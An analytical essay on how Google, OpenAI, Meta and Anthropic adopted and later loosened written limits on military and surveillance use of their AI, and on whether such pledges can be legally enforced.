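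A campaign to stop an activity would have to reach every capable supplier at about the same time. The joint letter was a small step in that direction, and the DeepMind organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their union in Britain. Palantir would be much harder to reach, because people who take a job there generally know that it sells to armies.

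## Pledges that were later changed

Staff protests against Project Maven helped bring about Google's 2018 AI principles, but management alone decided how long to keep them. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all loosened a written rule on military work, and none needed outside permission to do so.

| Rule | Adopted | Loosened | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | 7 June 2018 | 4 February 2025 | Nearly 6 years 8 months |
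| OpenAI: no "military and warfare" use | Probably by February 2023 | 10 January 2024 | About 11 months, if so |
| Meta: no military use of Llama | 18 July 2023 | 4 November 2024, for the US and close allies | 15½ months |
| Anthropic: no use for weapons or battlefield management, with no exception for governments | By 15 September 2023 | 6 June 2024 | At least 8 months |
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | 2024 | No known change | Over 2 years so far |

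### Google

Google announced its AI principles on 7 June 2018, after months of controversy over Maven (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). It listed four kinds of AI it would not design or deploy, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google described the principles as "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions.

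The pledge still allowed much military business, and Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. On the same day, its cloud division told customers that it would forgo certain government contracts.

In October 2018 Google dropped out of the contest for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the job. The second reason makes it hard to tell how much business Google lost because of its principles. In December 2022, with the pledge still in force, Google became one of four suppliers on JEDI's successor, worth up to $9 billion.

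Google's 2025 revision of its AI principles replaced fixed prohibitions with case-by-case judgement. In 2018 the company had promised to weigh benefits against risks for harmful technologies in general, but had ruled out weapons and abusive surveillance whatever the benefits. Under *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, Google weighs benefits against risks in every case. The company still promises to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", and Quartz quotes a new commitment to "appropriate human oversight". *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, treats the revision as a broken promise.

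Larger military deals followed. In December 2025 Google put Gemini on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for unclassified work with 3 million approved users, according to Urwin. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) reported that the classified deal of April 2026 amended a contract worth $200 million. But Google left one weapons project, the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest, after an ethics review, even though a year earlier it had deleted the rule that would have been the obvious reason to leave.

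### OpenAI

Until January 2024, OpenAI banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). An unofficial copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), dated 15 February, already includes the heading on physical harm. If OpenAI added the military examples with that heading, they lasted about eleven months, but its changelog does not record when it added them.

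The new policy barred users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. In the changelog, OpenAI said the revision made the policy clearer and added guidance for particular services, but did not mention the military. It gave a fuller reason after journalists asked. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and a spokesperson quoted by Verdict, a business news site, said it "was not clear" whether the old policy allowed such work.

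That reason would justify an exception for cybersecurity, but OpenAI removed the word "military" for every task. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the change could let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not help develop weapons in a narrow sense. She thought it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems around it. OpenAI later moved in the direction she expected, agreeing in December 2024 to work with Anduril on defences against drones and winning a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025.

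OpenAI's public promise about autonomous weapons changed more quickly. When it announced its classified deal in February 2026, OpenAI listed as a red line any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". OpenAI (2026) repeated this in a letter to Amnesty International on 12 May. On 8 July, it published principles that rule out weapons which select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization". Under these principles, a human need not approve "every discrete system action" if people have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the time limit.

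OpenAI's May wording of its red line would have prohibited a drone that picks its own targets inside an approved zone, but the July principles could allow one. The Pentagon contract never contained an outright ban, so the new wording brought OpenAI's public promise closer to the contract. The principles also permit offensive military operations and allow targeting work subject to closer review.

### Meta

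Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a ban on military use. Sixteen months later, its president of global affairs announced in a blog post that Meta was opening Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. The post, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), named 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir, but did not mention the ban. Gizmodo pointed out that the announcement departed from Meta's policy. Meta made the same exception for security agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and kept the ban for everyone else.

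Meta gives Llama away, so there are no military sales to compare before and after the change. The uses in Clegg's post show that the exception covered plainly military work from the start. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, which is close to office work, but Scale AI was adapting it for "planning operations and identifying adversaries’ vulnerabilities".

### Anthropic

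Anthropic loosened its rules in stages, mostly through private contract terms. Its September 2023 policy barred customers from using its products to design or use weapons or for "battlefield management applications", and made no exception for governments. In June 2024, Anthropic kept similar bans but gave itself the right to tailor them for certain government customers.

The first exceptions were modest. Anthropic's *Expanding Access to Claude for Government* allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as spotting sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The exceptions covered only models at the second level of Anthropic's risk scale, and the bans on weapons, disinformation and malicious cyber operations stayed in place.

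In October 2025 Axios reported, from a single unnamed source, that Anthropic planned to loosen its restrictions further by letting government customers conduct cyber operations with a human involved, get recommendations as well as analysis from Claude on foreign intelligence, produce war games and training material, and experiment with future uses. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms permitted offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic had still ruled out in June 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the two limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare had been in place "at all times".

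Meanwhile the public policy became more detailed. In November 2026, it barred ordinary customers from building software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", mounting weapons on drones, or tracking people through previously collected data. But Anthropic left the paragraph on tailored government contracts unchanged. Claude was reportedly proposing targets in Iran, which someone who read only the public prohibitions would not guess.

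OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, has a similar structure. It bans developing, buying or using weapons, and bars national security work without OpenAI's approval, but it lets OpenAI grant exceptions to particular partners. With both companies, the terms that apply to a military customer are in a contract that outsiders seldom see, and the parties can change them without changing the public policy.

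### The companies' reasons and the critics'

Google explained that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. It also argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" amid global competition. Fortune (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, signed the post.

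The point about general-purpose technology is somewhat persuasive, because Google wrote the 2018 pledge for products with an identifiable purpose, and Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure people. Google could have argued that the old wording already allowed it to sell Gemini to the Pentagon, at least until someone used Gemini to choose targets.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also changed the circumstances. Ukraine came to depend heavily on drones to defend itself, and an engineer who objected to analysing drone footage in 2018 could reasonably have thought differently by 2025. But the war does not explain why Google also dropped the surveillance pledge, since a democracy can defend itself without surveillance that violates international norms. Google gave no separate reason for dropping that pledge.

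Critics attribute the changes more to money and politics. Google revised its principles 15 days after President Trump returned to office, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it the contract that was later extended to classified work. Urwin argues that technology companies have taken the easiest course because the administration rewards those that cooperate. The timing fits this account, but it fits the security explanation about as well, because a government that fears foreign rivals will also spend more on AI.

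The argument that companies changed their pledges to help democracies defend themselves explains Meta's and Anthropic's changes better than Google's and OpenAI's. A company with that aim could have exempted democracies and kept its ban for everyone else. Meta did roughly that, and Anthropic wrote exceptions for selected agencies. Google and OpenAI deleted the restrictive wording for every military, although OpenAI's July 2026 principles give priority to the United States and democratic allies.

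Meta had other interests too. It announced the exception days after news broke that Chinese military researchers had adapted Llama, when it had good reason to show its loyalty. Fortune (2024) read Clegg's post as an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one. American officials were then debating whether open-weight models were a security risk, and they would find it harder to restrict a model that the armed forces relied on.

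Better models are the most convincing reason for some of Anthropic's changes. Axios' source said that improved capability and reliability had made Claude safe to use for more national security work. Anthropic also kept its ban on lethal autonomous warfare because it thought Claude was still too unreliable for it, which is consistent with reliability guiding its decisions. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, doubted in 2024 that language models were accurate enough for any part of warfare, and expected their errors to kill civilians. Better models don't justify relaxing limits on surveillance, because they make it more intrusive.

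### Why a principle is easy to withdraw

A company can usually change its published principles without anyone else's agreement. The other party to a contract can refuse a change or ask for something in return, but Google's 2018 announcement had no other party. Google and Anthropic have also warned that their rules may change. In 2024, the list of banned applications on Google's AI site came with the words "this list may evolve", and Anthropic calls its usage policy "a living document".

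American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it. An engineer who had turned down a better-paid job because of Google's weapons pledge might try this argument, but would have to show that Google had promised to keep the pledge. Google's warning that the list might evolve suggests that it made no such promise.

Consumer protection law is a little more promising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. A company that advertised that it did no weapons work while secretly selling targeting software would be deceiving customers who chose it for that reason. But a company that openly withdraws the pledge first deceives nobody about its future work, so the law gives a company planning weapons work a reason to delete its pledge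 rather than keep it.

Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, and a federal agency is unlikely to sue a company for helping the Pentagon. State laws allow some private claims. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court let an activist sue Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. California voters have since restricted such suits to people who lost money or property. A subscriber who paid for a chatbot because of a false pledge might qualify, but would probably recover only the subscription fee.

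Investors who sue for securities fraud must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered to investors, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Courts tend to treat ethical codes as aspirations. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had promoted its code of conduct and then broken it. Google's phrase "concrete standards" sounds firmer than an aspiration, but investors would still struggle to show a loss, because a large defence contract is more likely to raise a share price than lower it.

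Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that balance, and they generally need 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed. Courts also defer to informed directors who have no personal interest in the decision. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A court would probably accept a board's decision whether it concluded that this mission requires arming democracies or forbids it.

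Who controls the board matters more than how the mission is worded. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's company, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors. Either body could appoint people who want to keep a limit on military use, but neither has a published duty to preserve any particular limit.

The public benefit form can still protect managers who refuse a contract, because shareholders cannot easily accuse them of neglecting profit. Anthropic told the district court that giving up limits it considered essential "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The form helps Anthropic defend that argument, but it would not have stopped the company from accepting the Pentagon's terms.

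### DeepMind's conditions of sale

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a ban on military and intelligence use that, unlike a published principle, was a promise to a specific party. The main public evidence for the ban is Demis Hassabis's account, and neither company has published the sale agreement. Outsiders therefore do not know how the agreement defined military use, how long the ban was to last, which country's law governed it or whether the parties could waive it.

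In theory, this could have been the strongest ban. If English law applied, a court would normally grant an injunction to enforce a clear promise not to do something, without requiring proof of financial loss. That would have avoided the problem of damages, which weakens most use restrictions. But someone would have had to bring a claim, and the founders had become Google executives.

DeepMind also had outside investors, who did not go to work for Google. They included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, and Founders Fund, the firm of Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel. The two would probably have disagreed about whether to enforce the ban. It is unknown whether the agreement gave investors any right to enforce it, and a court might refuse an injunction to someone who had watched military sales for years without objecting.

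In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. The combined laboratory develops Gemini, which the Pentagon may now use for classified work. If the 2014 condition still bound Google and meant what Hassabis said, such use would seem to breach it. The condition may have expired, the parties may have released Google from it, or Google may think it covers only technology from before the merger. Google has not publicly said which explanation applies. Hassabis, the person best placed to object, co-signed the 2025 post that accompanied the end of Google's weapons pledge.

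Founders who want such a condition to last would need to give the right to enforce it to someone who won't later work for the buyer, such as a charity with its own money and lawyers. They would also need to require the buyer to report military sales to that body. Few buyers would accept these terms without paying less for the company, so the founders would have to be willing to accept a lower price.

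### Rules that became stricter

Companies have also tightened their rules, usually after bad publicity. Microsoft strengthened its checks on national security customers in June 2026, after its inquiry into the Israeli surveillance archive. It did not change its ban on mass surveillance of civilians, which had failed to keep the archive off its servers. Smith, Microsoft's president, says the company has insisted on that ban for more than two decades.

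OpenAI's November 2026 policy requires intermediaries to get approval to give others direct access to its models. This could help OpenAI identify its indirect customers, which it could not easily do when Israel's military used its models through Azure. A company that only builds a model into an application does not need this approval. A contractor making military software would instead need approval under the separate rule on national security uses, and OpenAI would have to trust the contractor to ask. The new rule may not affect Azure, because Microsoft has its own partnership agreement with OpenAI.

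### Narrow and broad pledges

Narrow pledges have generally lasted longer. OpenAI's and Meta's bans on all military use each lasted less than a year and a half before the company deleted the ban or exempted its own government. Google's pledge, which allowed most military work other than weapons and abusive surveillance, lasted more than four times as long as either. Anthropic gave up its broader restrictions on government use one after another but kept the two narrow ones. OpenAI's general ban on weapons has also been in its policy since January 2024, though approved partners can now get exceptions.

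This comparison covers only a few cases, and it makes narrow pledges look more durable than they are. Google made its promise four years before ChatGPT, when it had no general-purpose model that an army would want for every kind of task. The broad bans came just before military demand for language models took off, so the companies that made them were seriously tempted to drop them almost at once. Google dropped its pledge soon after it faced the same demand.

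A narrow rule may also last because the company gives up little revenue by keeping it. Google could sell the Pentagon cloud services worth billions while its weapons pledge was in force. Vague wording also helps a rule last, since a company that promises only "appropriate" human oversight will rarely need to withdraw the promise. Anthropic's two limits are the only rules in the table that a company is known to have kept after a major customer demanded their removal, and Anthropic lost that customer by keeping them.
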